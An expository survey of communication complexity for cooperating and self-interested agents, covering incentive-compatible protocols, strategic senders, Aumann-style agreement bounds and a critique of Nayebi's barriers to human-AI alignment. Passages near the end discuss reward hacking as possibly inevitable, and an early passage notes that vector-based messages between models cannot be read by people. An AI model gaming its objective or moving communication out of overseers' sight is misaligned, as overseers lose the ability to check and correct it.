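Language models send tokens, the words and word fragments of their vocabulary, rather than bits. A token chosen from a vocabulary of V tokens carries at most log₂ V bits, or about 15 to 17 (Liu, *Beyond tokens*, 2026). Dividing the number of bits required by this maximum gives a lower bound on the expected number of tokens (*When LLMs Develop Languages*, 2026). At 17 bits per token, sending the INDEX table with 1,024 entries takes at least 61 tokens, while the question and the reply could take one token each.

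Ordinary text is far less compact. Chu and Shen's agents send facts as labelled entries such as "E017=1", each of which takes several tokens to convey one bit of the table. Some researchers therefore let models exchange their internal vectors directly. Liu estimates that one vector has a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits, enough in principle for the whole table, although a receiver may not be able to extract that much. The agents still need to convey the same number of bits, and people can no longer read the messages.

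## How many more bits do self-interested agents need?

The protocols in the previous section work because both agents follow them, but a self-interested agent may gain by sending a different bit. Fadel and Segal define the communication cost of selfishness as the number of extra bits agents must exchange when the protocol must also make honesty each agent's best choice. The protocol may include payments to or from the agents, and a designer carries out the decision and payments that the messages determine.

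Fadel and Segal use two standards of honesty. A protocol meets the ex post standard if an agent would still choose to be honest after learning everything the others know, provided the others are honest too. It meets the weaker Bayesian standard if honesty is best on average, given the agent's beliefs about the others.

### One hour of computing time

Suppose two agents want the same hour on a shared computer, and the designer wants to give it to the agent that values it more. Agent 1's value is 1, 2, 3 or 4. Agent 2's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5. Honest agents need only three bits. Agent 1 sends its value in two bits, and agent 2 replies with one bit indicating who should get the hour.

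Agent 2 is easy to motivate. If it pays agent 1's reported value for the hour, it will want the hour only when its own value is higher. Agent 1 is harder to motivate under the ex post standard. Its price can't depend on its own report, because when agent 2's value is 0.5, for example, every report wins and agent 1 would choose the cheapest. The price can't depend on agent 2's value either, because agent 2 has said only who should get the hour. That leaves one fixed price, and no fixed price works:

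- If the price is 2.5 or less, an agent 1 with a value of 3 gains by reporting 4 when agent 2's value is 3.5.
- If the price is above 2.5, an agent 1 with a value of 2 gains by reporting 1 when agent 2's value is 1.5, because it then avoids paying.

Fadel and Segal show that no other three-bit protocol works, but five bits are enough. Agent 2 uses three bits to say which two whole numbers its value lies between, and agent 1 pays the lowest report that would have won.

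Under the Bayesian standard, the three-bit protocol is enough. When agent 1 wins, the designer charges it half of its report, which is agent 2's average value in those cases. With a value of 3, agent 1 expects to gain 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 by reporting 3, and only 0.8 by reporting 2 or 4. But if agent 2's value is 3.5, agent 1 would gain more by reporting 4 than by reporting 3, so this protocol fails the ex post standard.

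### The expert and the manager

The ex post standard can require extra bits because the designer needs more information to set the payments. The Bayesian standard can require them because the protocol has to keep information from the agents. Fadel and Segal show this with an example of an expert and a manager.

Suppose a machine has k settings, each of which makes a different product. The manager wants one of the k products, and the expert knows which setting makes each one. The expert also has private preferences among the settings, perhaps because some require less work. Nobody can check the product before the payments are final.

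If the expert is honest, the manager names the product and the expert replies with the setting. This takes about 2 log₂ k bits, or 8 bits for 16 products. As in the INDEX problem, the manager saves bits by asking first, because the expert then sends only the entry for that product.

Telling the expert the product shortens the conversation, but it also lets a self-interested expert name its favourite setting. Payments don't prevent this. The expert would name whichever of settings 3 and 5 is right only if the difference between the two payments exactly cancelled its preference. The designer doesn't know that preference, and the expert can't state it exactly in a finite number of bits because it can take any value in a continuous range.

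Now suppose the expert must list the setting for every product before it learns which one the manager wants. If all 16 products are equally likely, each setting has a 1/16 chance of being used whatever list the expert sends, so the expert gains nothing by lying. But there are 16! possible lists, so the expert needs log₂(16!) ≈ 44.25 bits, which rounds up to 45. The manager then uses four more bits to name the setting.

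This guarantee is fragile because the expert gains nothing by telling the truth either. If it thought the manager was especially likely to want product 7, it would list its favourite setting for that product.

The manager can save some bits by revealing its goal in stages. Fadel and Segal prove that whenever the expert has narrowed down what the manager might want, it must already have revealed which group of settings makes those products. Otherwise it could still choose the group it likes best. The following protocol for 16 products obeys that rule:

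1. The expert says which eight settings make products 1 to 8, without saying which makes which. This takes 14 bits.
2. The manager says in one bit whether it wants one of those eight products.
3. They divide the remaining products in the same way until one is left. The expert sends 7, 3 and 1 more bits, and the manager sends one bit each time.

The total is 29 bits. At every stage the remaining settings are all equally likely to be used, no matter how the expert divides them, so the expert never gains by lying.

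The same rule leads to a lower bound. Fadel and Segal show that, with probability at least one half, the expert must at some point reveal the settings for a group containing between a quarter and half of the products. Even the smallest such group, with k/4 settings out of k, can be chosen in C(k, k/4) ways. Any protocol that keeps the expert honest therefore needs at least ½ log₂ C(k, k/4) bits, which is about 0.41k when k is large.

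| Products | Honest expert, product named first | Proven minimum for a self-interested expert | Goal revealed in stages | Complete list first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 6 | 29 | 49 |
| 32 | 10 | 12 | 60 | 123 |
| 1,024 | 20 | 413 | 2,030 | 8,780 |

For 16 products, the proven minimum for self-interested agents is below the number of bits honest agents use, so it doesn't establish that self-interested agents need more. For 1,024 products, self-interested agents need at least 20 times as many bits as honest ones. The expert doesn't have to send its complete list, but even the protocol with stages takes about 2k bits, exponentially more than 2 log₂ k.

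Fadel and Segal asked whether selfish agents would need fewer extra bits if their preferences were less finely graded or if honesty only had to be approximately best. Rubinstein and Zhao (2021), in *The Randomized Communication Complexity of Randomized Auctions*, show that the gap can still be exponential in both cases. In their example, a buyer wants any one item from a private list, and the price depends on the list. An honest buyer can name one item from its list at random, together with the price, in on the order of log n bits for n items. A selfish buyer would name a lower price. To keep the buyer honest, the seller can ask for the complete list, choose an item from it at random and charge the price for that list. A buyer that sends a false list will probably get an item it doesn't want. Rubinstein and Zhao prove that any incentive-compatible protocol that earns a fixed share of the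 best possible revenue needs on the order of n bits.

### Why the cost is at most exponential

Fadel and Segal prove that if honest agents need c bits, self-interested agents need at most 2ᶜ − 1. The bound holds under both standards, as long as some system of payments could make honesty the best choice when agents report everything they know. Some decisions fail this condition. For example, no payments can make agents honest if the designer wants to give the computer to the agent that values it least.

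The proof replaces the conversation with simultaneous reports. Each agent states in advance which bit it would send at each of its turns, for every possible history. The protocol tree has at most 2ᶜ − 1 branching points, and each requires one bit. The designer then works out from these reports how the conversation would have gone.

Simultaneous reports solve both problems. Each agent reports before hearing anything, so it can't adapt its report to what others want. The designer also learns enough to set the payments. If two types of an agent would act identically in every conversation, they always lead to the same decisions, so the designer can treat them as one type and charge what it would have charged after a full report.

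For the three-bit protocol in the computing example, the bound is seven bits, but five bits are enough because agent 1 needs only four of its possible strategies and agent 2 needs only five. For a 20-bit conversation, the bound is more than a million bits.

### Payments that contain a whole string

Fadel and Segal knew of no case in which the ex post standard required many more bits. In *Informational Overhead of Incentive Compatibility*, Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues found decisions where the standard multiplies the number of bits needed by about the number of agents, assuming that agents who lose pay nothing. Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues then proved in *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* (2021) that the standard can require exponentially more bits, even with only two agents.

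In their example, Bob has a string of n binary digits and doesn't care about the outcome. Alice has a position i and one of four sets of preferences. The outcome must be number i or i + 1, and for some of Alice's preferences the right choice depends on Bob's digit at position i. If both are honest, Alice sends her position and preferences and Bob chooses the outcome. This takes on the order of log n bits, such as 13 bits for a string of 1,000 digits.

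Rubinstein and colleagues choose Alice's preferences so that her payments have to reflect Bob's digits:

- If the digit at position i is 0, two types of Alice that are almost indifferent between i and i + 1 must get different outcomes. If one outcome paid noticeably more, both types would claim it, so the two payments must be almost equal.
- If the digit is 1, two types that both value i + 1 by about 2ⁱ more than i must get different outcomes. The payment for i must therefore be about 2ⁱ higher, or both would claim i + 1.

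Suppose Bob's string is 101. The payment falls by about 2 from outcome 1 to outcome 2, by about 0 from 2 to 3, and by about 8 from 3 to 4. The total drop is about 10, which no other three-digit string gives. Anyone who knows the payments for the first and last outcomes can therefore work out Bob's whole string. Two runs of the protocol are enough to learn both payments, so a single run needs at least about n/2 bits. For 1,000 digits, that is about 500 bits instead of 13.

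The example requires Alice's values to range from 2⁻ⁿ to more than 2ⁿ, which is hard to imagine in practice. With two agents, self-interest can add many bits only if the payments take many bits to write. If payments can be written in K bits, the agents can run the honest protocol and then add the payments, for at most K extra bits.

Dobzinski and Ron (2020), in *The Communication Complexity of Payment Computation*, independently found an exponential gap, and one of their two proofs doesn't need such long payments. That proof uses three agents, Alice, Bob and Charlie, and Bob and Charlie each hold a string of bits. To make the decision, the agents only have to check whether both strings have a 1 at one particular position. To set Alice's price, they have to find out whether both strings have a 1 at any shared position. This is the DISJOINTNESS problem, so the number of bits they must exchange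 grows linearly with the strings' length, even though the price is short.

### When honesty adds few bits

Fadel and Segal describe a solution that adds few bits when the goal is an efficient decision, meaning one that maximises the agents' total value. The agents first find the decision with any honest protocol. Each then reports how much the decision is worth to it, and the designer pays each agent the sum of the others' reports. An agent's own value plus its payment equals the total value, so it wants the efficient decision. Its own report affects only the others' payments, so it gains nothing by misreporting. If five agents each report their value in 10 bits, this adds 50 bits, however long the original conversation was.

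The drawback is that the designer has to pay everyone. Babaioff and colleagues consider this impractical in many settings, but they find that standard single-item auctions don't need these payments. The agents find the highest bidder, then the highest bidder among the rest, who reports its value as the price. This takes at most three times as many bits as finding the winner alone.

Other conditions also keep the cost low:

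- Fadel and Segal prove that if a decision can meet the ex post standard with enough communication, any honest protocol for it can meet the Bayesian standard with suitable payments and no extra bits. They assume that the agents' private information is independent.
- With two agents whose values each have γ bits of precision, the ex post standard adds at most 2(γ + 1) bits for any decision that can meet it.
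- Dobzinski and Ron show that random payments can avoid the exponential cost for agents that care only about their average payoff. In many settings, the correct price depends on the area under a curve that shows what the agent would have received at each lower value. The designer can measure the curve at one random point and charge a price that is right on average.

Randomness can even shorten a protocol that would otherwise never end. Suppose the seller's best auction gives a buyer an item with a probability p that has infinitely many binary digits. In Rubinstein and Zhao's protocol, the buyer sends the digits one at a time, and the seller compares each with the corresponding digit of a hidden random number between 0 and 1. They stop at the first difference, after two digits on average, and the buyer gets the item if p is larger. Until then, the buyer learns only that all its digits have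 matched, which doesn't help it cheat.

The method for reaching efficient decisions with few extra bits works only if the agents find the best decision exactly. In an auction of many items, finding it can take exponentially many bits even when the agents are honest, so designers settle for an approximation. An agent that is paid the total value may then gain by lying to correct the protocol's mistakes.

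*Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (Ron, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) studies auctions with three bidders, each of whom either wants one particular bundle or never values a bundle above the sum of its parts. An honest protocol can guarantee half of the best total value with a number of bits polynomial in the number of items. A deterministic protocol that meets the ex post standard needs exponentially many bits to guarantee more than about 37% of that value. For several more common types of bidders, the best known protocols of this kind do far worse than honest ones, but nobody has proved that the gap is unavoidable.

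### How much can a receiver extract?

Vora and Kulkarni (2020), in *Information Extraction from a Strategic Sender*, study how much a receiver can learn from a self-interested sender over a given channel, rather than how many extra bits a given decision needs. Their model has no payments. The receiver commits in advance to how it will interpret each message, and the sender then chooses the message that suits it best.

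In their example, there are three states, 0, 1 and 2. The table shows the sender's payoff for each conclusion the receiver might reach.

| True state | Receiver concludes 0 | Receiver concludes 1 | Receiver concludes 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

If the receiver believes every message, the sender reports state 0 as "1" and may report state 1 as "2". The receiver can then count on identifying only state 2 correctly. It does better by announcing that it will interpret "1" as state 2. The sender can then lead the receiver to conclude only 0 or 2, and in state 0 the sender prefers the truth. The receiver therefore identifies states 0 and 2 correctly, but always mistakes state 1 for state 2.

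To find the best rule in general, Vora and Kulkarni draw a line between two states if the sender would be at least as happy for the receiver to mistake one for the other as to identify it correctly. In this example, lines join 0 to 1 and 1 to 2. The receiver can recover at most as many states as there are in the largest group with no lines between its members, which here is 0 and 2.

When the sender observes a long sequence of states and cares about its average payoff, the number of sequences the receiver can recover usually grows exponentially with their length. Vora and Kulkarni call this growth rate the sender's information extraction capacity. Over a noisy channel, the receiver can recover information without error at the sender's capacity or the channel's error-free capacity, whichever is lower. If the sender's capacity is two values per symbol and the channel could carry three, the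 receiver gets two. A better channel would not help, just as a third bit did not help the cheap-talk sender whose bias was 0.04.

This works only if the receiver keeps to its announced rule. Vora and Kulkarni also count only perfect recovery, so a receiver that tolerates occasional errors might learn more.

### Do AI agents meet the assumptions?

Payments and penalties for lying must matter to the agents, and each agent must recognise that honesty is its best choice. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) therefore treats it as an empirical question whether such protocols keep their guarantees when run by language-model agents whose values are described in natural language.

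Independence is doubtful too, because agents that read the same documents hold related information. Fadel and Segal show that the exponential upper bound then fails. In their example, one agent has a string of m binary digits and must say whether the number of 1s is odd or even, but privately prefers one of the answers. Another agent knows one digit of the string, and the first agent doesn't know which. An honest agent needs to send only one bit. The designer can keep a selfish agent honest by asking for the whole string and imposing a large fine if the digit the other agent knows is wrong. Any protocol that works needs at least log₂ m bits, so the number of extra bits grows without limit as the string gets longer.

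The bound also fails under the ex post standard if one agent's information affects what the outcome is worth to another. Suppose a used car is worth slightly more to a mechanic than to its owner, and slightly less to any other buyer. An honest buyer needs one bit to say whether it is a mechanic. To keep a selfish buyer honest, the designer must set a price very close to the owner's value, so the owner has to report that value almost exactly.

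The ex post standard also assumes that the other agents follow the protocol, which a faulty or hijacked agent may not do. Rubinstein and colleagues describe an auction in which Alice bids first and the winner pays the other's bid. Bob bids 1 unless Alice bids 8, in which case he bids 9. If Alice's value is 8, she does better by bidding 9. The dominant-strategy standard requires honesty to be best even against such behaviour. Rubinstein and colleagues prove that meeting it can take exponentially more bits than meeting the ex post standard. *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (2026) reports the same gap for finding the most valuable allocation in a well-studied class of auctions.

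Some AI systems are easier to design for than the theory assumes. In the expert-and-manager example, nobody can check the product in time. If the designer can check the product later and fine the expert more than it could gain from any setting, the eight-bit conversation works again. Software agents can often test results this way, for instance by running another agent's code.

The designer must also be able to commit to the decision and the payments. Without a designer, the agents might promise each other payments, but each would choose promises that benefit itself. In the component game, the sender would be honest if it had to refund more than its gain of 1 for each accepted bad component, and both players would earn 0.4 on average. But if the sender chooses the refund, it earns more by offering only one third. The receiver then breaks even by accepting every component, and the sender earns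 0.8 on average without conveying any information.

Geffner (2026), in *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, studies such promises when somebody verifies the state afterwards, and finds that the order matters:

- If the receiver commits first and the sender second, at least one equilibrium achieves the highest possible total payoff, but others can be worse than without payments.
- If the sender commits first, the total is at least what the players would get from the best fixed action, but in some games they can't do better than babbling.
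- If both commit at once, the total can fall below that of every equilibrium of the original game.

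## Does talking until they agree pool what agents know?

Honest agents with a common goal still have to decide when to stop talking, and one natural rule is to stop when they agree. Two agents following this rule state their estimates, revise them after hearing each other's, and repeat until the estimates match. If they reason perfectly and start from the same probabilities, they always reach agreement. But they may agree on an estimate that neither would hold if they had shared their evidence.

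### Why the agents cannot agree to disagree

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two agents must have the same estimate of a quantity, such as the probability that a component is good, if three premises hold:

- Common prior: the agents started from the same probabilities.
- Bayesian updating: each agent's estimate is the one that Bayes' rule gives for its evidence.
- Common knowledge of the estimates: each agent knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows its own, and so on without end.

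Suppose Alice's estimate is p and Bob's is q, and both are common knowledge. Consider all the states that are still possible given only what is common knowledge. Whatever Alice has observed within this set, her estimate is p, so the average over the whole set is also p. The same argument for Bob gives q. Because they have the same prior, the set has only one average, so p equals q even if neither agent knows what evidence the other has.

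With different priors, the last step fails. If Alice started from 0.2 and Bob from 0.8, and neither has any evidence, they can keep repeating these numbers and Bayes' rule will give neither a reason to change theirs. Scott Aaronson notes in *The Complexity of Agreement* that much of the criticism of Aumann's theorem concerns the premise that agents share a prior. He also describes the defence that whatever made two people's priors differ, such as different teachers, can itself count as evidence they received after starting from the same prior.

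### A conversation between two sensors

Agents rarely start with common knowledge of each other's estimates, but they can reach it by talking. The economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that if the number of states is finite and agents take turns stating their current estimates, their estimates become equal and common knowledge after finitely many messages.

Suppose exactly one of a machine's nine modules is faulty, and each is equally likely to be at fault. Alice and Bob want to know the probability that it is module 3 or 4, the two under warranty. Alice's sensor reports whether the fault is in modules 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Bob's sensor reports whether it is in modules 1–4, 5–8 or 9. Each knows how the other's sensor works but not what it reported. The fault is in module 1, so Alice's sensor reports 1–3 and Bob's reports 1–4.

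| Speaker | Estimate | What the listener infers |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1/3 | The fault is not in modules 7–9, or she would have said 0. Bob still considers 1–4 possible. |
| Bob | 1/2 | The fault is in modules 1–4, or he would have said 0. Alice still considers 1–3 possible. |
| Alice | 1/3 | The fault is not in module 4, or she would now be certain and say 1. Bob is left with 1–3. |
| Bob | 1/3 | Nothing new. They agree. |

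Alice gives the same estimate twice, but Bob learns something from the second one. If the fault had been in module 4, her sensor would have reported 4–6, Bob's answer would have ruled out 5 and 6, and her estimate would have changed. They would also have reached the agreed estimate of 1/3 by showing each other their sensor reports.

These inferences require each agent to know what the other would have said in every possible situation. They also lead to behaviour that is rare among people. In one of Aaronson's examples, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies that she puts it at 90%. She should then expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. He will combine what he learns from her number with his own evidence, and she cannot predict whether that evidence will put his estimate above or below hers.

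### How many messages agreement takes

Aaronson found that honest people can reach agreement without talking for too long, though he had expected that the length of the conversation might prevent it. When estimating a quantity between 0 and 1, two agents need at most 1/(δε²) messages to bring their estimates within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ under the prior. With ε and δ both equal to 0.1, that is at most 1,000 messages, whether there are nine possible states or 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

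The proof tracks the average square of the agents' estimates. When Alice states her estimate a, Bob combines it with everything he already knew to form a new estimate b. Averaged over all states,

E[b²] = E[a²] + E[(b − a)²].

If the two estimates still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the last term is more than δε². Each message therefore raises the average square by more than δε² until the agents agree. The average square can't exceed 1, because the estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the agents must agree within 1/(δε²) messages. In the example with nine modules, the average square rises from 2/27 to 3/27 and then to 4/27, where it stays.

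An exact estimate can have many digits, so Aaronson also considers two-bit messages. Both agents can work out what an onlooker would estimate after hearing the whole conversation but seeing no other evidence, so each agent only has to say whether its own estimate is higher, lower or about the same. The number of messages is still on the order of 1/(δε²), but the constant in the proof, which Aaronson did not try to make small, is 3,072. With ε and δ equal to 0.1, the proof only guarantees agreement within about three million messages.

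Stating estimates is not always the fastest way to agree. Aaronson constructs a case in which agents who state their estimates need almost 1/ε² messages to agree, while a different protocol needs only two short messages.

The number of states matters if the agents have to be right. Two agents who each hold n bits of evidence must exchange on the order of n bits to approximate a randomly chosen function of that evidence to within 0.1. They can agree after exchanging far fewer because the estimate they agree on may be wrong. Agreement is also guaranteed only in a share 1 − δ of cases, and Aaronson conjectures that agreeing to within ε in every state can take on the order of n bits.

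### Two bits that may or may not match

*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) shows that agents can agree perfectly without being accurate. Alice and Bob each hold one fair random bit and want to know whether the bits match. Like the order agent and the delivery agent, they learn nothing by exchanging percentages, because each says 50% whichever bit they hold. Their estimates are equal and common knowledge from the start, so they agree without sharing any information about their bits.

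Agreement can also lead to poor decisions. Bedaywi and colleagues prove that agents can agree immediately on which action is best and still get only a tiny fraction of the available payoff.

Frongillo and colleagues call an agent's estimate accurate if it is close to what the agent would believe knowing both agents' observations. They prove that agents who agree have accurate estimates when their observations are substitutes, meaning that each is worth less to someone who already has the other. The two bits are instead complements, because each is useless alone but decisive when combined with the other.

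The exact condition has to hold throughout the conversation. Let σ be Alice's observation and τ Bob's, and let S and T be the sets of observations that the messages so far have left possible for each of them. Write Err for the average squared error of the best estimate, given the information in brackets. The observations are rectangle substitutes if, for every S and T,

Err(S, τ) − Err(σ, τ) ≤ Err(S, T) − Err(σ, T).

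The left side is how much Alice's observation reduces the error of someone who already knows Bob's observation. The right side is how much it reduces the error of someone who has only heard the conversation. For the matching bits, the left side is 1/4 and the right side is 0 at the start, so the condition fails. If both agents made the same observation, the left side would be 0 and the condition would hold. It also holds, with the two sides equal, when the agents estimate a weighted sum of two independent numbers and each knows one.

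The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example with nine modules, Alice's report reduces the error by 3/81 for someone who knows Bob's report and by 2/81 for someone who knows neither, so the condition fails, yet the conversation still ended at the right estimate. Bedaywi and colleagues cite a related positive result for observations that are independent once the state is known, such as two tests of one component with unrelated errors.

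Even with substitutes, the guarantee requires very close agreement. In the version with explicit constants in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), the agents must reduce the typical gap between their estimates to about 0.00006 to guarantee a typical error of at most 0.1. With Aaronson's short messages, the number of bits grows as 1/ε³, where ε is now the average squared error the agents will tolerate. When the observations are rectangle substitutes, another protocol reaches agreement using on the order of log(1/ε) bits.

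Developers who want agents to pool information by exchanging estimates therefore need to know how the evidence is divided. Agents that inspect the same component probably hold evidence that is close to substitutes. Agents that each receive a different part of a document may well hold complements, and should exchange the facts themselves rather than estimates.

The measure of agreement also matters when the event is rare. If Alice puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in ten billion and Bob puts it at one in a hundred, they agree to within 0.01, although Bob thinks the catastrophe is a hundred million times more likely than Alice does. Frongillo and colleagues extend both results, the limit on the number of messages and the link to accuracy, to measures that treat this as a large disagreement.

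### People and AI systems with different priors

People who want an AI system to act in accordance with their values need it to judge outcomes roughly as they do. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, treats this as a problem of reaching agreement. There are N agents, some human and some AI, and M tasks. Each task has up to D possible states and an objective that scores every state between 0 and 1. The objectives might be helpfulness, honesty and privacy, and the agents might exchange ratings as messages. The agents succeed if, on every task, any two of them have expected scores within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ.

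The agents are honest, but they do not need a common prior. The distance between two priors, ν, is the sum over all states of the difference between the probabilities they assign. Nayebi's procedure handles each task in two stages:

1. The agents pass their expected scores around until their beliefs are compatible with some common prior.
2. They adopt that prior and continue as in Aaronson's protocol until they agree.

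The number of messages this takes is at most on the order of

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

The first term comes from the first stage. A surprising message lets at least one agent tell apart states it could not tell apart before. With D states, this can happen to each agent at most D − 1 times, so it happens fewer than ND times in all. If the agents form a ring and talk only to their neighbours, each such step can take on the order of N messages, which gives on the order of N²D messages per task.

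The first stage relies on disagreement producing a surprise, but it is unclear how this applies to the two agents who start from 0.2 and 0.8 and have no evidence. Each agent's estimate is the same in every state, so neither can learn anything about the state by hearing the other's.

The second term comes from extending Aaronson's bound to N agents and dividing the permitted failure probability among all pairs and tasks. It appears larger than necessary, because Aaronson's bound for N agents has δε² in the denominator, whereas Nayebi's proof uses δ²ε². With Aaronson's version, the second term becomes M²N⁵/(δε²). For two agents, one task and ε = δ = 0.1, the term falls from 1.28 million to 32,000, ignoring constants.

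Nayebi also proves lower bounds for the hardest problems.

| Protocols covered | Bits needed, on the order of |
|---|---|
| All protocols | MN² log(1/ε) |
| Protocols that first establish a common prior and change beliefs only gradually | MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) |

The general bound builds on an example of Aaronson's. Two agents each hold a random whole number and want to agree, to within ε, on the sum, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each has to reveal the leading digits of its number, which takes about log₂(1/ε) bits. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi 2025), the first version of the paper, uses sums of this kind and adds up the bits for every pair of agents and every task. The agents in this construction share a common prior, so different priors don't cause the growth in bits.

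The second bound does depend on different priors. It applies when each bit of a message can change the relative likelihood of any two states by at most a fixed factor. The agents then have to reconcile their probabilities for D states in small steps. Nayebi considers this limit realistic because agents usually revise their beliefs a little at a time.

### What noise and limited computing add

These bounds assume that agents calculate instantly. A real agent can't average over every state, so it estimates from a sample, and a small sampling error can change its message from "about the same" to "higher". In Aaronson's solution, agents add a little random noise to their estimates. The noise hides such errors, and agents with unlimited computing power still agree within O(1/(δε²)) messages.

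The agents need much more computation than communication. To interpret a message, an agent samples many states and works out what the other would have said in each. That requires the same calculation for the earlier messages, so each new message multiplies the work. Aaronson's procedure takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), regardless of the number of states. Without a common prior, the first stage of Nayebi's procedure can take a number of messages proportional to D, so the time can grow exponentially with D.

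Nayebi calculates an example with two agents, a common prior, one task and very loose requirements (ε = δ = 1/2). If nobody should be able to reliably tell the agents from perfect Bayesians, the formula gives a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits. Nayebi's proof works for noise that becomes gradually less likely towards the edges of its range, but not for noise that is equally likely throughout it.

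### From the bounds to real systems

In a talk in June 2026, Nayebi concluded that aligning AI systems with "all human values" is not tractable, and that reward hacking is inevitable when the state space is large and agents have limited computing power. Reward hacking occurs when a system earns a high score in ways its designers did not intend. Nayebi recommends using small sets of objectives, such as keeping systems open to human correction, and focusing tests on the situations where safety matters most.

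Neither people nor AI systems are perfect Bayesians, but Nayebi argues that if ideal agents need many messages to agree, then noise, limited computing and dishonesty can only make agreement harder. Nayebi presents the algorithms as proof that agreement is possible, not as something to build. Nayebi also accepts that agents may sometimes need to agree only on the best action rather than on expected scores, which the framework can represent with a different objective.

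The first reply is convincing about the agents, but the lower bounds for ideal agents also assume a problem contrived to be as hard as possible. Ordinary agents may need fewer messages than those bounds when the problem is an ordinary one.

With 1,000 objectives, ten agents and ε = 0.01, the general lower bound is about 660,000 bits, leaving constants aside, or 83 kilobytes, which is less than many photographs. The bound becomes prohibitive only if the number of objectives is astronomical, as in Nayebi's example of one objective for every state. Human values might be that numerous and unrelated, but the theorem does not show that they are.

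The factor N² is doubtful for agents that can relay messages. In the example with sums, one agent could act as coordinator, collect the others' rounded numbers and send back the total. A hundred agents would then need 198 messages instead of a separate exchange for each of 4,950 pairs. Adding up the pairs therefore doesn't prove that every protocol needs a number of bits proportional to N².

The number of states matters less if agents can state facts. Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no facts, and each of two agents knows a different ten. There are about a million possible states, so the first term of the upper bound is about four million messages. But the agents can list their facts in 20 bits, after which both know the state and their priors no longer matter. The lower bound that contains D does not apply here, because it assumes that no message rules out a state with certainty. Language-model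 agents send such messages all the time. Gradual updating becomes more realistic when the receiver has reason to doubt what it is told.

The number with 19 trillion digits comes from an upper bound for one procedure, so it doesn't show that agents need that many steps. Nayebi also proves a lower bound for procedures based on sampling. If two agents' priors differ by ν, they may need on the order of 1/ν samples to detect the difference. To make this exponential in D, Nayebi sets ν to about e⁻ᴰ, which for 100 states is roughly 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Before any evidence arrives, a difference that small changes the expected score by even less, so the agents would already agree for any practical ε. The difference matters only if they care about what happens in the rare state.

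Samples miss rare states, and some of those may be dangerous. This supports Nayebi's advice to focus testing on dangerous situations. But reward hacking also requires a system to find such states and prefer them, and the sampling bound does not cover either.

Nayebi's criterion also requires only agreement, not accuracy. If Alice were a person and Bob an AI system, they would meet it before exchanging any messages about their two bits, although neither would know whether the bits match.

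## How hard is it to find a short conversation that leads to a good decision?

Two honest agents may need to exchange only a couple of bits to reach a good decision, yet have no practical way to work out which bits to send. Communication complexity counts only the bits used by the best protocol, so it leaves out the difficulty of finding that protocol. Bedaywi and colleagues study protocols that have to be short, useful and quick to find.

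In their model, Alice and Bob each make an observation. The observations may be correlated, and everyone knows the probability of each pair. Alice and Bob exchange bits, and then Charlie, who makes no observation but hears the conversation, takes an action. All three get the same payoff, which depends on the action and both observations. Having Charlie act instead of Alice or Bob makes little difference, because either of them could choose one of the m possible actions and tell him which in about log₂ m bits.

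For a target payoff a, CC_a is the fewest bits a protocol can use to achieve an expected payoff of at least a, however hard that protocol is to find.

Suppose Alice and Bob run copies of a program with version numbers from 1 to 1,000, and their versions never differ by more than one. Each matching pair, such as 5 and 5, is 1.5 times as likely as each differing pair, such as 5 and 6, so the versions match 43% of the time. Charlie earns 1 if he correctly says whether they match, and 0 otherwise. Without any messages, he can always say "different" and be right 57% of the time, so CC_0.57 is 0. If Alice and Bob each tell him whether their number is odd, which takes two bits in total, he can always be right. One bit would not be enough, so CC_1 is 2.

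A person may spot this trick, but a program has to search for it. If Alice sends a single bit, a rule for her message assigns 0 or 1 to each of her 1,000 possible numbers, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible rules.

A randomly chosen rule is a poor substitute for one found by searching. Bedaywi and colleagues construct a task in which Alice has one of n numbers and a single well-chosen bit gives a payoff of 1. If Alice instead sorts the n numbers at random into 2ᵏ groups and uses k bits to name the group containing hers, the expected payoff is at most ½(1 + √(2ᵏ/n)). For a million numbers and ten bits, this bound is 0.516, barely above the 0.5 expected from a coin toss.

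### Sorting observations into classes

The main theorem of Bedaywi and colleagues gives a method that finds a protocol with an expected payoff of at least a − δ, for any margin δ above 0. If each agent has at most n possible observations, the method runs in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, m and 1/δ. The number of bits the agents send is at most on the order of

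2^(CC_a) · min(m, 2^(CC_a)) / δ².

This is exponential in CC_a but does not depend on n. The theorem assumes suitably scaled payoffs, a condition that holds automatically when each pair of observations has one right action worth 1 and every other action is worth 0.

The method sorts observations into classes and replaces the payoffs within each pair of classes by their average:

1. Put all of Alice's observations in one class and all of Bob's in another, so that each action has a single average payoff.
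2. Look for a set of Alice's observations, a set of Bob's and an action for which these averages give the wrong payoff by at least ε. The error counts in proportion to how often the observations occur.
3. If there is such a combination, split the classes along the two sets and recalculate the averages.
4. Repeat until no such combination remains.
5. When the agents make their actual observations, each says which class its observation belongs to. Charlie takes the action with the highest average payoff for that pair of classes.

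In the example with version numbers, "same" at first has an average payoff of 0.43 everywhere. But its payoff is always 1 when both numbers are odd, which happens 21% of the time, so the averages are wrong by about 0.12. Splitting both agents' numbers into odd and even makes every average exactly 0 or 1, and the method stops.

Finding the largest error in step 2 is intractable, so the method uses an algorithm by Noga Alon and Assaf Naor that finds an error of at least a fixed fraction c of the largest. Each split raises the average squared payoff by at least (cε)². As in Aaronson's proof about agreement, this average cannot exceed 1, so the method makes at most about 1/(cε)² splits.

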